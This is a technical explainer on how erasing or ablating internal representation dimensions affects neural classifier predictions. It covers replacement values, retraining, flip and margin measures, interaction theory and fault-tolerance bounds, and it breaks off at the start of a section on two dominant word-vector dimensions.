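# Robustness of neural classifier predictions to erasing internal representation dimensions

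## What it means to erase a dimension, and how the effect is measured

A neural classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a word with its part of speech or a photograph with its type of scene. It computes the label through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them using weights fixed by training, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. These lists are the classifier's representations of the input. Erasing a dimension means overwriting one number in such a list with a value that carries no information about the input, then running the remaining layers as usual. If the label stays the same, the prediction is robust to that erasure.

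Researchers use erasure to find out which parts of a network matter for its output. The reasoning comes from neuroscience, where a brain region is presumed to take part in a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues draw this parallel in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and note that erasure can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. In an artificial network, an experimenter can delete exactly one neuron, a precision that neuroscientists cannot match, as Morcos and Barrett point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018). Erasure is also called ablation or, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, knockout.

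### Dimensions and directions

A dimension, or unit, is one coordinate of a representation. In the part-of-speech classifier from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), each word is represented by 50 numbers. The network takes in the numbers for a word and its neighbours in the sentence, passes them through two intermediate layers of 50 units each, and chooses one of 45 tags. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images over most of the 2010s, a layer slides each of its filters across the picture to produce a grid of numbers called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) treats each feature map as one unit and erases all of its numbers together.

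A language model is also a classifier, with a very large set of labels. It reads a text and scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the correct label is "John".

A network does not necessarily store each piece of information in a single coordinate. Geiger and colleagues review a long line of work on neurons that help represent several concepts at once. In the simplest case, rotating the coordinate system separates these concepts into different coordinates. Many experiments therefore erase a direction, which is a weighted combination of dimensions. A single dimension is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

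### Ways to erase

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a general definition. Let A(x) be the value that some component of the network takes on input x. The experimenter replaces A(x) with another value a and leaves everything else in the network alone. The erasure is total if a is statistically independent of x, so that later layers can learn nothing about the input from it. Several choices of a meet this condition:

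- zero;
- the mean of A over a set of inputs;
- the value of A on another input, drawn at random (resampling);
- the constant that does the least damage on average, which Li and Janson call optimal ablation and find by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to apply, but it has no special meaning inside a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as arbitrary to the model, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard the mean as slightly more principled for the same reason. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes the information the original value carried about the input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the harm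 from deletion reflects how much the component mattered, but the measured damage includes both, so the choice of replacement can change the result.

Optimal ablation replaces a dimension with the constant that does the least damage, which keeps spoofing as small as any total erasure can. If a replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected damage is an average over the constants it could equal, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The best constant therefore does no more damage than zero, the mean or resampling. It may still do some damage, because every available value may convey something false.

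Some common interventions erase a value only partially. Adding random noise leaves part of the original value in place. Replacing the value with one from a carefully matched input preserves whatever the two inputs share, which is often what experimenters want. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" while the experimenter overwrites some of its activations with those from "The Louvre is in". This changes only the landmark and preserves the language, the grammar and the fact that the sentence concerns a location.

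Erasing a direction means projecting it out of the representation h. If u is a vector of length one along that direction, the new representation is h − (u·h)u, where u·h measures how far h extends along u. For example, if h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u·h is 2.6 and the result is (1.44, −1.08). Both coordinates change, but the new vector has no component along u. If u points along a coordinate axis, the formula sets that one dimension to zero.

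### Erasing in a trained network, or training again without the dimension

All of these procedures erase dimensions from a trained network at test time, with its weights fixed, so they show what that particular network depends on. Another procedure removes a dimension and retrains the network, which shows whether the remaining dimensions carry enough information for the task. The two approaches can produce very different results for the same dimension.

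The clearest demonstration uses input pixels rather than hidden dimensions. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant cut the trained network's accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the labels, and the trained network failed because the altered pictures were so different from those it had learned from.

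Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial case with 16 input dimensions. All 16 share a source of noise, but only 4 carry information about the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed dimensions in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative dimensions and started on the informative ones. The fitted model probably uses the uninformative dimensions to subtract the shared noise from the informative ones, so it depends on them even though a retrained model does not need them.

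If accuracy holds up after retraining, the removed dimension may have been useless, or it may have been useful but redundant, with a copy of its information elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy is gone. Retraining also produces a different network from the one under study. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues that accuracy after retraining is limited by the mutual information between the modified data and the class, meaning how much one reveals about the other. This is a property of the data and only indirectly of the original classifier. A claim that a prediction is "robust to erasing a dimension" is therefore incomplete without stating which of the two procedures was used.

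### Measures of the effect

Overall accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, is the simplest and coarsest measure. Morcos and colleagues plot it against the number of units erased, over many random orders of erasure. A steep early fall indicates that the network depends on few units. But overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) erased a single unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on the class "youth hostel" fell by 23 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the drop for each class and the largest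 such drop, as well as the overall drop.

Accuracy can also stay the same because changes cancel. If an erasure turns ten correct labels into wrong ones and ten wrong labels into correct ones, accuracy does not change, though twenty predictions have. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from compressed models, which are models shrunk, for instance, by storing the weights with fewer digits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), accuracy usually shifted by no more than 2%, while 5% or more of the answers could change. The paper called these changes flips. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models differed in which items they got right. Compression disturbs every weight a little, whereas erasure disturbs a few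 activations a lot, so these rates do not carry over to erasure. Changes can still cancel in the same way, so a study of erasure that reports only accuracy may miss most of the changed labels.

Definitions of a flip vary slightly. Singh counts items that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts every item whose top option changes, including changes from one wrong answer to another, so its definition is the one that measures whether a prediction stays the same. For language models, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) feeds the same text to the original and altered models and counts the positions where the top next token differs. A flip rate also needs a baseline, since numerical differences between runs might change a few labels. *Sirius-Tiamat* obtains one by rerunning the unaltered model with other batch sizes and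 row orders.

Accuracy and the number of flips change only when a label changes. The margin, which is the score of the originally predicted class minus the score of its nearest rival, shows how close a label is to changing. The label changes when erasure pushes the margin below zero. A classifier turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so a margin of m means that the predicted class is e^m times as probable as the rival. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 between the scores of the two names, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. This difference is a margin against one fixed rival, so a third word could in principle score higher than both names.

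The loss, which training minimises, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Li and Janson compute it against the network's original predictions instead of the correct labels. The two versions differ where the network was originally wrong, because an erasure that corrects a mistake lowers the loss against the correct labels but raises the loss against the original predictions.

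Li and colleagues turn the loss on the correct label into an importance score, averaged over examples:

importance = (loss after erasure − loss before) / loss before

A score of 1 means the loss doubled, and a negative score means the classifier did better without the erased item. (The formula printed in their paper reverses the subtraction, which contradicts the paper's own tables; the order above agrees with them.) The score can also be computed for whole words. In one film review with a negative label, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" gave −0.90, so nine tenths of the loss disappeared. In one of their networks, "masterpiece" scored 104. A score that large probably reflects a tiny loss before erasure more than an enormous one after it.

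### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its last representation has five dimensions. On one input, the dimensions contribute 1.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4 to the margin. Each contribution is the dimension's value times its weight. The margin m is their sum, 2.0, in favour of the correct label. With two classes, the probability of that label is 1/(1 + e^−m), which is 0.88 here. Erasing a dimension sets its contribution to zero.

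| Contributions erased | Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Importance score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | – | correct |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 1.9 | unchanged |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.087 | −0.3 | unchanged |
| 1.2 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.554 | 3.4 | unchanged |
| 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.744 | 4.9 | flips |

The first dimension is by far the most influential. Erasing it nearly triples the loss but doesn't change the predicted label. Erasing any two dimensions also leaves the label unchanged, because the largest two contribute only 1.7 of the 2.0 margin. The label changes when a third dimension is erased, although that dimension has little effect when erased alone. Replacing values with their averages, instead of zero, would do less harm if those averages favour the same label. For example, if the first dimension contributes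 0.9 on a typical input, replacing it with its mean leaves a margin of 1.7, while setting it to zero leaves 0.8.

An erasure that leaves the label unchanged can have a higher importance score than one that flips it. Removing a contribution of 1.2 from an input with a margin of 6 lowers the label's probability only from 0.998 to 0.992, but the score is 2.3. Removing the same contribution from an input with a margin of 1 flips the label, but the score is only 1.5. This happens because the score divides by the loss before erasure, which is smallest when the classifier is most confident. The score can rank the dimensions for a given input, but the margin is also needed to tell whether the prediction is at risk of changing.

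The example is easy to follow because the margin is just a sum over the dimensions. In a deep network, further layers process the altered representation before the margin is computed, so the effect of erasing several dimensions need not equal the sum of their individual effects. This leaves three questions for theory and experiment: whether the label stays the same when one influential dimension is erased, whether it stays the same when several dimensions in the same layer are erased together, and what happens when the erased dimensions are in several layers.

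## What mathematics says about one erasure, several, and several layers

### The margin condition

The last step of most classifiers is linear, so the margin over any one rival class is a sum of contributions, as in the earlier example with five dimensions, plus a constant:

m = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here cᵢ is the value of dimension i times the difference between the two classes' weights on it, and b is the difference between their constants. Setting dimension i to zero lowers the margin m by cᵢ and changes no other term, so setting several dimensions to zero lowers it by the sum of their contributions. The label flips exactly when the erased contributions add up to more than m. The same rule holds when dimensions are set to their means instead, except that cᵢ is then the contribution minus its average.

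In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) applies this criterion to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Suppose the decision depends only on the sign of a linear function of that sum, and deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. Deleting a set of terms then flips the decision exactly when their combined contribution exceeds the margin.

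In the last layer, a prediction survives the erasure of any one dimension if the largest contribution is smaller than m. It survives the erasure of any k dimensions if the k largest contributions sum to less than m. We can check this by sorting the contributions, without trying every combination of k dimensions.

Khemais uses the criterion to construct a case in which no single erasure changes the label. The correct answer leads by a margin of 1, and each of three components contributes 0.5 to that margin. Erasing one component leaves a margin of 0.5, but erasing all three leaves −0.5, which flips the label. Overwriting one component with its value from an input that has the opposite answer also flips the label, because that value contributes −1 instead of 0.5 and lowers the margin to −0.5. The label survives each single erasure because the margin is larger than any one contribution. An experimenter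 who tried only single erasures might wrongly conclude that the components are unimportant or that later layers repair the damage.

With a linear readout, the effects of erasing dimensions add exactly for the margin over a fixed rival, but they may not for other measures, such as the margin over the nearest rival. Suppose the predicted class leads rival B by 1 and rival C by 3, and each of two dimensions contributes 1.75 to the lead over C and nothing to the lead over B. Erasing either dimension leaves the margin at 1, because B is still the nearest rival. Erasing both puts C ahead of the originally predicted class by 0.5.

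Two erasures that each lower the margin raise the loss together by more than the sum of their separate increases, because the loss rises more steeply as the margin shrinks. In the five-dimension example, erasing the two largest contributions together raises the loss by 0.427, while the increases from erasing each alone sum to 0.319.

Counting flipped labels adds further distortion, so a count alone cannot show whether two dimensions interact inside the network. For example, two dimensions might each contribute 1.5 to the margin. If the margin is 2, neither erasure alone flips the label but erasing both does, which looks super-additive (the joint damage exceeds the sum). If the margin is 1, either erasure flips the label and adding the other makes no difference, which looks sub-additive. In both cases, erasing both dimensions lowers the margin by exactly 3, the sum of their contributions.

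### OR and AND

Real interactions appear once a nonlinear layer follows the erased dimensions. Suppose two units, a and b, both equal 1 on some input. ReLU(z), a nonlinear function that many networks use, returns the larger of z and 0. A single ReLU can build a circuit that needs at least one of the units, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), or one that needs both, ReLU(a + b − 1).

| Units erased | Sum, a + b | OR (either suffices) | AND (both needed) |
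|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single losses added up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint loss | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR circuit, erasing either dimension alone does no damage, but erasing both does, so the damage is super-additive. In the AND circuit, erasing either one does as much damage as erasing both, so the joint damage is half the sum of the individual damages.

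Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both the OR and AND cases, although the practical implications are opposite. In an OR circuit, a unit is redundant because the other can produce the output alone, so the output survives the erasure of either one. In an AND circuit, erasing either unit destroys the output, so a second erasure is redundant.

Part of the confusion arises because people add up different quantities. Two exact copies of a one-bit label hold one bit each, but together they still hold only one. The sum of the parts, two bits, exceeds the whole, and a standard index in neuroscience counts that excess as redundancy. Erasing either copy alone loses nothing, while erasing both loses one bit, so the sum of the individual losses is less than the joint loss. A sum that exceeds the whole therefore indicates redundancy when it adds up information held, but a lack of redundancy when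 it adds up losses from erasure.

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) defines separate counts for redundancy and vulnerability. The degree of redundancy of a piece of information is the number of units that can each supply it alone. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of units whose individual loss would destroy it. Three copies of a label have redundancy 3 and vulnerability 0. If the label instead records whether an odd number of three random bits are 1, no bit alone reveals anything about it and all three are needed, so redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3. Low redundancy does not always mean high vulnerability, because both counts are 0 when any two of three units can supply the information but no single unit can. In that case, the information survives the erasure of any one unit but not of any two.

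### A decomposition for any number of erasures

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the gap between joint and single effects. Write Y(R) for the output after erasing the set of components R, and Y(∅) for the output of the intact network. For any set C,

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the single effects + sum of int(T) over every subset T of C with two or more members

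The interaction term of a pair is

int(a, b) = [Y(b) − Y(a, b)] − [Y(∅) − Y(a)]

This is the damage from erasing a after erasing b, minus the damage from erasing a in the intact network. It is +1 for the OR circuit and −1 for the AND circuit. For larger sets, int(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), where the sum runs over all subsets R of T and |T| is the number of members of T. The proof sums int(T) over all subsets T. Every intermediate output Y(R) appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain.

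Vaidyanathan and colleagues state the theorem for overwriting components with their values from a second input. The proof uses only the list of outputs, so it also holds for erasing to zero or to the mean, for single dimensions as well as whole components, and within one layer or across several. But because the formula assumes nothing about the network, it cannot predict the joint effect of several erasures from their individual effects. Researchers have to measure the interaction terms, and n components have 2ⁿ − n − 1 of them, which is 1,013 for ten components and over a million for twenty.

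Measuring only pairs of erasures, a common shortcut, can give the wrong loss for larger groups. In a system of three units where any one suffices, erasing one or two does no damage, so all the pairwise terms are zero and the three-way term is the whole loss of 1. If any two of the three suffice, each pair has an interaction of +1, and the three-way term is −2 because the pairwise terms add up to 3 while the joint loss is 1. Using only the pairwise terms to predict the effect of erasing all three units would therefore give no loss in the first system and three times the actual loss in the second.

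The terms also depend on how the output is measured. In the linear example above, erasing both dimensions raised the loss by 0.109 more than the sum of the increases from erasing each alone. The formula counts that excess as an interaction, even though the two dimensions do not interact in the margin. Experimenters should therefore report the scale on which they computed an interaction term.

### Curvature limits the interaction

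The maximum size of an interaction depends on the curvature of the later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this relationship for one component, M, and the paths around it. In a transformer, M adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries everything that earlier layers and the other components of the same layer have added. This other content is the bypass, B. The later layers receive M + B and compute the output Ψ(M + B).

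Now take a second input, on which the component and its bypass have the values M′ and B′. Replacing M with M′ has one effect while the bypass carries the original input and possibly another while it carries the second input. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

[Ψ(M + B) − Ψ(M′ + B)] − [Ψ(M + B′) − Ψ(M′ + B′)]

Each bracket is the slope of Ψ added up along the path from M′ to M. The two brackets differ only if the slope changes as the bypass moves from B′ to B, and the rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative. Adding up that rate over both movements gives the bound

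|interaction| ≤ ‖M − M′‖ × ‖B − B′‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the curvature is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, in any direction, over the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums. The interaction can equal the bound. In one dimension, with Ψ(z) = z², M = B = 1 and M′ = B′ = 0, the interaction is (4 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 2. The second derivative is 2 and both distances are 1, so the bound is also 2.

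The interaction vanishes if either the component or its bypass is the same on both inputs, or if Ψ is linear over the parallelogram. It also vanishes if the later layers process the component and its bypass separately and add the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this last condition in transformers made with Tracr, a tool that translates hand-written programs into network weights and stores each variable in its own set of directions. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Trained networks lack this separation, and in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the interactions between attention heads are substantial.

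The derivation of the bound for a component and its surroundings also covers two dimensions erased in one layer. If the erasures move dimensions 1 and 2 by δ₁ and δ₂, their interaction term equals −δ₁δ₂ times an average of the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope of the output along dimension 1 changes as dimension 2 moves. The damage is sub-additive when the mixed derivative is positive, as in the product h₁h₂ (a smooth AND), and super-additive when it is negative, as in h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂ (a smooth OR).

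Halving both displacements cuts the interaction to roughly a quarter but the single effects only to about half. Adding up single effects should therefore work reasonably well for dimensions that stay close to their replacement values. It is least reliable for dimensions that erasure changes a lot, which are often the influential ones. Replacing a dimension with its mean usually changes it less than replacing it with zero, so interactions should be smaller.

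### Erasures in two layers

In a linear network, erasures within one layer add exactly, but erasures in two different layers need not. Let an experimenter set one coordinate to zero in an early layer and another in a later layer. Some of the signal that leaves the early coordinate may travel through the later one. Each single erasure removes that signal, and the sum of the two losses counts it twice. Subtracting it once gives an exact identity:

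joint loss = early loss + late loss − signal that passes through both erased coordinates

The last term is the early coordinate's value, times the weight from that coordinate to the later one, times the weight from the later one to the output.

For example, suppose a network starts with the representation (1, 1). Each of its two blocks adds half of coordinate 2 to coordinate 1, and the output is the final value of coordinate 1.

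| Where the experimenter zeroes coordinate 1 | State entering block 2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| before block 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| after block 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| at both points | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The single losses sum to 2.5, but the joint loss is 1.5. The sum counts the initial 1 in coordinate 1 twice, because it passes through both erasure points. The later erasure makes the earlier one irrelevant here because coordinate 1 never feeds into coordinate 2. A residual network carries each coordinate forward by default, so such overlap is likely whenever someone erases the same dimension at several depths.

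The shared signal can also be negative, and then the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Let an early unit u and a constant input both equal 1. The next layer computes p = 1 − u, which is 0, and q = u, which is 1, and the output is p + q = 1. Erasing u gives p = 1 and q = 0, so the output is still 1. Erasing p changes nothing, because p was already 0. Erasing both gives an output of 0. Unit p is a backup, meaning a part whose contribution matters only once another part is removed, and it replaces the lost signal without any nonlinearity. A rise in later activity that replaces an erased signal is therefore not evidence of a special repair mechanism.

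To extend the identity to any number of layers, we subtract the signal that passes through each pair of erased coordinates, add back the signal that passes through each set of three, and continue with alternating signs. In a linear network, these signals equal the interaction terms of the general decomposition, up to sign.

Nonlinear layers add a further effect, which Khemais isolates in a single transformer block. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, writes to the residual stream. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then reads the stream and adds its own output. The additive theory requires that each component contribute fixed directions scaled by input-dependent amounts, that deleting one contribution leave the others unchanged, and that the readout be linear. Erasing part of the head violates the second requirement because the MLP then reads a different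 input. (The "low-rank" in Khemais's title describes the erasures, which project a few directions out of the weights. Khemais also assumes that the contributions span few directions, but no theorem uses that assumption quantitatively.)

If r is the stream before the erasure, η the part of the head's output that the erasure removes, and g the MLP and the normalisation step before it, then the MLP's output changes by g(r − η) − g(r). To a first approximation, this change is the slope of g times −η, and the error grows with the square of the size of η if the curvature of g is bounded. When an experimenter erases only the MLP, η is zero and the additive theory is exact for that block.

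Khemais tested this on five small four-layer transformers trained to recall values from a list of pairs. The networks were designed with a linear readout, and the erasures removed fitted directions from heads and MLPs, not single dimensions. Across 39 combinations of erased components, the additive theory tended to predict the networks' answers less well when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that cleanly separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 combinations failed to do so across the full set of 39. The size of the interaction is therefore useful for ranking combinations by how well the additive theory predicts them, but it does not give a threshold below which adding up effects is safe.

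In one of the five networks, whose task had two question formats, a larger erasure undid the damage a smaller one had done to the first format. Erasing directions from one head made the network give a particular wrong answer to 93% of questions in the first format, while it still answered 96% correctly in the second. Also erasing directions from the same block's MLP restored the first format to 99.7% correct but produced wrong answers to 98% of questions in the second. This can happen even in a purely additive network, because erasing a component that pushes towards the wrong answer raises the margin. Robustness to a set of erasures therefore does not guarantee robustness to part of that set.

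### How much damage is possible at most

Engineers who build neural networks into hardware face a similar problem when units break. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) ask how many units can stop working before the output changes too much, without retraining. A unit that "crashes" in their sense sends zero, which is equivalent to erasing it.

Their simplest result concerns a network with one hidden layer whose units take values between 0 and 1. The network approximates some target function to within ε′, and its users can accept an error of ε. If the largest weight from any unit to the output is w, the network tolerates

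number of failed units ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Each lost unit removes at most w from the output, where w is the largest weight and activations are at most 1. With a spare accuracy of 0.2 and a largest weight of 0.05, any four units can fail. The bound is tight because an adversary can reach it in the worst case by picking the units with the largest weights and an input on which those units are close to 1. A network with the smallest possible number of units for its task tolerates no failures, so any tolerance comes from surplus capacity.

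In deeper networks, an error in one layer spreads to every unit in the next. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, give the total for f_l failures in each layer l of a network with L layers:

Erf = Σ_l C_l × f_l × K^(L−l) × w^(L+1) × Π_{l′>l} (N_l′ − f_l′) × w^(l′)

In layer l, C_l is the largest output of any unit, N_l is the number of units, and w^(l) is the largest absolute value of any weight entering the layer. w^(L+1) is the same maximum for the weights into the output. K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, so a change of d in a unit's input changes its output by at most K × d. The network tolerates the failures if Erf is smaller than ε − ε′. If a classifier's output is the margin itself, the label it gives an input cannot flip if Erf is below the margin on that input.

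The factor N − f appears because failed units in later layers cannot pass on errors from earlier ones. This is the same overlap as in the two-layer identity, and it makes the bound for failures in several layers smaller than the sum of the bounds for each layer alone.

The bound on the effect of one failure depends on the layer where it occurs. In a network with 100 units per layer, weights no larger than 0.1 and the standard sigmoid function, whose steepest slope is 1/4, one failure in the last hidden layer can move the output by at most 0.1. Each layer further back multiplies this bound by 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5, so with ten hidden layers, the bound for one failure in the first layer is about 381. This is correct but useless, because the output is a weighted sum of 100 units that are each between 0 and 1, and with weights no larger than 0.1 it cannot move by more than 10. If the multiplier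 were below 1, for instance because of smaller weights, the bound would be smaller for early failures than for late ones.

The formula assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one, every unit operates at its steepest point, and all errors push in the same direction. In trained networks, many weights are small, sigmoid units often operate on the flat parts of their curve, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the largest weights with average ones to estimate the damage from an average failure. They report that this is less pessimistic, and that experiments on small random networks and on classifiers of handwritten digits support it as a safe estimate. Testing every combination of failures instead is infeasible even for small networks, since there are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 50 failed units out of 150.

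However, the average is the wrong guide when a researcher deliberately erases the most influential dimensions, because this is much closer to the adversarial worst case than to random hardware failure. The formulas also cover only plain feed-forward networks, so they do not apply directly to transformers, which have attention and residual connections.

### How much damage is unavoidable

Information theory gives a bound from the opposite side. Gutknecht and colleagues treat the units of a layer as sources of information about the label Y. They measure the information that only unit j can supply by the conditional mutual information I(Xⱼ; Y | the other units), the reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Xⱼ when all the other units are already known. Erasing unit j raises the remaining uncertainty by exactly this amount, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a random draw, and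 later layers cannot recover the lost information.

If the loss is the usual one, computed with base-2 logarithms, the increase after an erasure splits exactly into two parts:

increase in loss = information lost + change in decoder mismatch

Decoder mismatch is the extra loss that arises because the later layers do not make the best possible use of what they receive. Perfectly retraining the readout would remove this loss and leave only the information term. For example, if a representation holds two perfect copies of a label, erasing one loses no information, but a network with fixed weights that reads only the erased copy still fails.

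Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate. With M classes and an error rate p, the remaining uncertainty about the class is at most h(p) + p log₂(M − 1) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the intact layer determines which of ten classes is correct, and an erasure destroys one bit of that information, no readout can have an error rate below about 13.5%.

The argument also applies to sets of units and makes the OR and AND patterns precise. For two units, the unavoidable loss from erasing both, minus the sum of the unavoidable losses from erasing each alone, equals the information unit 2 would provide without unit 1 minus the information it provides with unit 1 present. This difference is positive if the units are copies and negative if each is useful only in combination with the other.

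Gutknecht and colleagues tested the single-unit version on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They set each unit of three five-unit layers to zero in ten trained networks, 150 erasures in all. The information available only from a given unit predicted how much accuracy fell when that unit was erased, with a rank correlation of 0.72 overall and between 0.47 and 0.83 within layers. None of five common measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights, correlated significantly with the fall in all three layers. When the researchers switched off one random unit of a layer at each training step, erasing a unit of that layer afterwards reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

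A layer of five units has little room for spare copies of information, so the unavoidable loss is large enough to be informative. In an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 units per layer, Gutknecht and colleagues found that the information about the input held by only one unit was zero, up to numerical error, in every layer. The same may well be true of a wide trained classifier. Erasing one dimension would then cause almost no unavoidable damage, while the worst-case bound could exceed any change the output can undergo, so only experiments can determine where the actual damage falls between the two.

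## Removing dominant word-vector dimensions and retraining

In 2016, Li and colleagues removed the two most influential dimensions from a set of word vectors, one after the other, and retrained the classifiers that used the vectors. Accuracy hardly changed, which indicates that the remaining dimensions held enough information for a new classifier to perform about as well. The experiment does not show that a classifier can withstand the loss of its most important dimensions without retraining.

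### Eight tasks and two dominant dimensions

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Li and colleagues used two standard kinds, GloVe and word2vec, each with 50 dimensions. For each of eight tasks, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units and tanh activations, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

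In three of the tasks, the network reads a window of five words from a sentence and labels a word's part of speech, whether it belongs to the name of a person or place (named entities), or whether it begins or continues a phrase (chunking). In the other five tasks, the network receives a single word and predicts its prefix, suffix, sentiment, length in characters (which the paper calls shape) or frequency. The frequency task requires predicting a number, the logarithm of how often the word occurs in Wikipedia, so it is scored by mean squared error, where lower is better.

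After training, the researchers set one input dimension at a time to zero and computed its importance score, the relative rise in the loss. With word2vec, some dimensions mattered more than others, and related tasks shared a few of the important ones. For instance, part-of-speech tagging and chunking both relied on dimension 34. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both and retrained again.

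| Task (GloVe vectors) | Test words | All 50 dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 | All 50, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 124,202 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.857 |
| Named entities | 42,723 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Chunking | 45,470 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Prefix | 5,076 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.317 |
| Suffix | 7,752 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.239 |
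| Sentiment | 446 | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| Shape | 10,126 | 0.256 | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Frequency (error) | 15,050 | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.861 |

With both dimensions removed, accuracy rose slightly on six of the seven classification tasks and fell by 0.6 points on the seventh, shape. These differences are small, and the paper reports only one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs, so the gains are not good evidence that removal helps.

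### What the stable accuracies show

Li and colleagues computed the importance scores by erasing a dimension from a trained network, but measured the accuracies only after retraining. They never report the original network's accuracy with dimension 31 set to zero. The dimension's high score means that erasing it raises the network's loss a lot, but doesn't show how many predicted labels would change, and the paper gives no margins from which to calculate this. The original part-of-speech tagger might have kept or lost most of its 91.2% accuracy.

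Dimension 26 became dominant only after retraining produced new weights, so for the same reason it does not count as a backup.

The dip in sentiment accuracy to 0.818 is probably noise. It amounts to about 17 of the 446 test words, and each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Accuracy also returned to 0.860 when dimension 26 was removed as well as dimension 31. Missing information cannot explain the dip, because the network that lost only dimension 31 had more information than the one that lost both.

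Frequency looks like an exception. The error rose by only 2% without dimension 31, but by 18% without dimensions 26 and 31. Dimension 26 may have compensated for most of the loss of dimension 31. However, Li and colleagues did not train a network with only dimension 26 removed, so it is unclear whether removing both raised the error by more than the sum of the individual increases.

### Why these two dimensions

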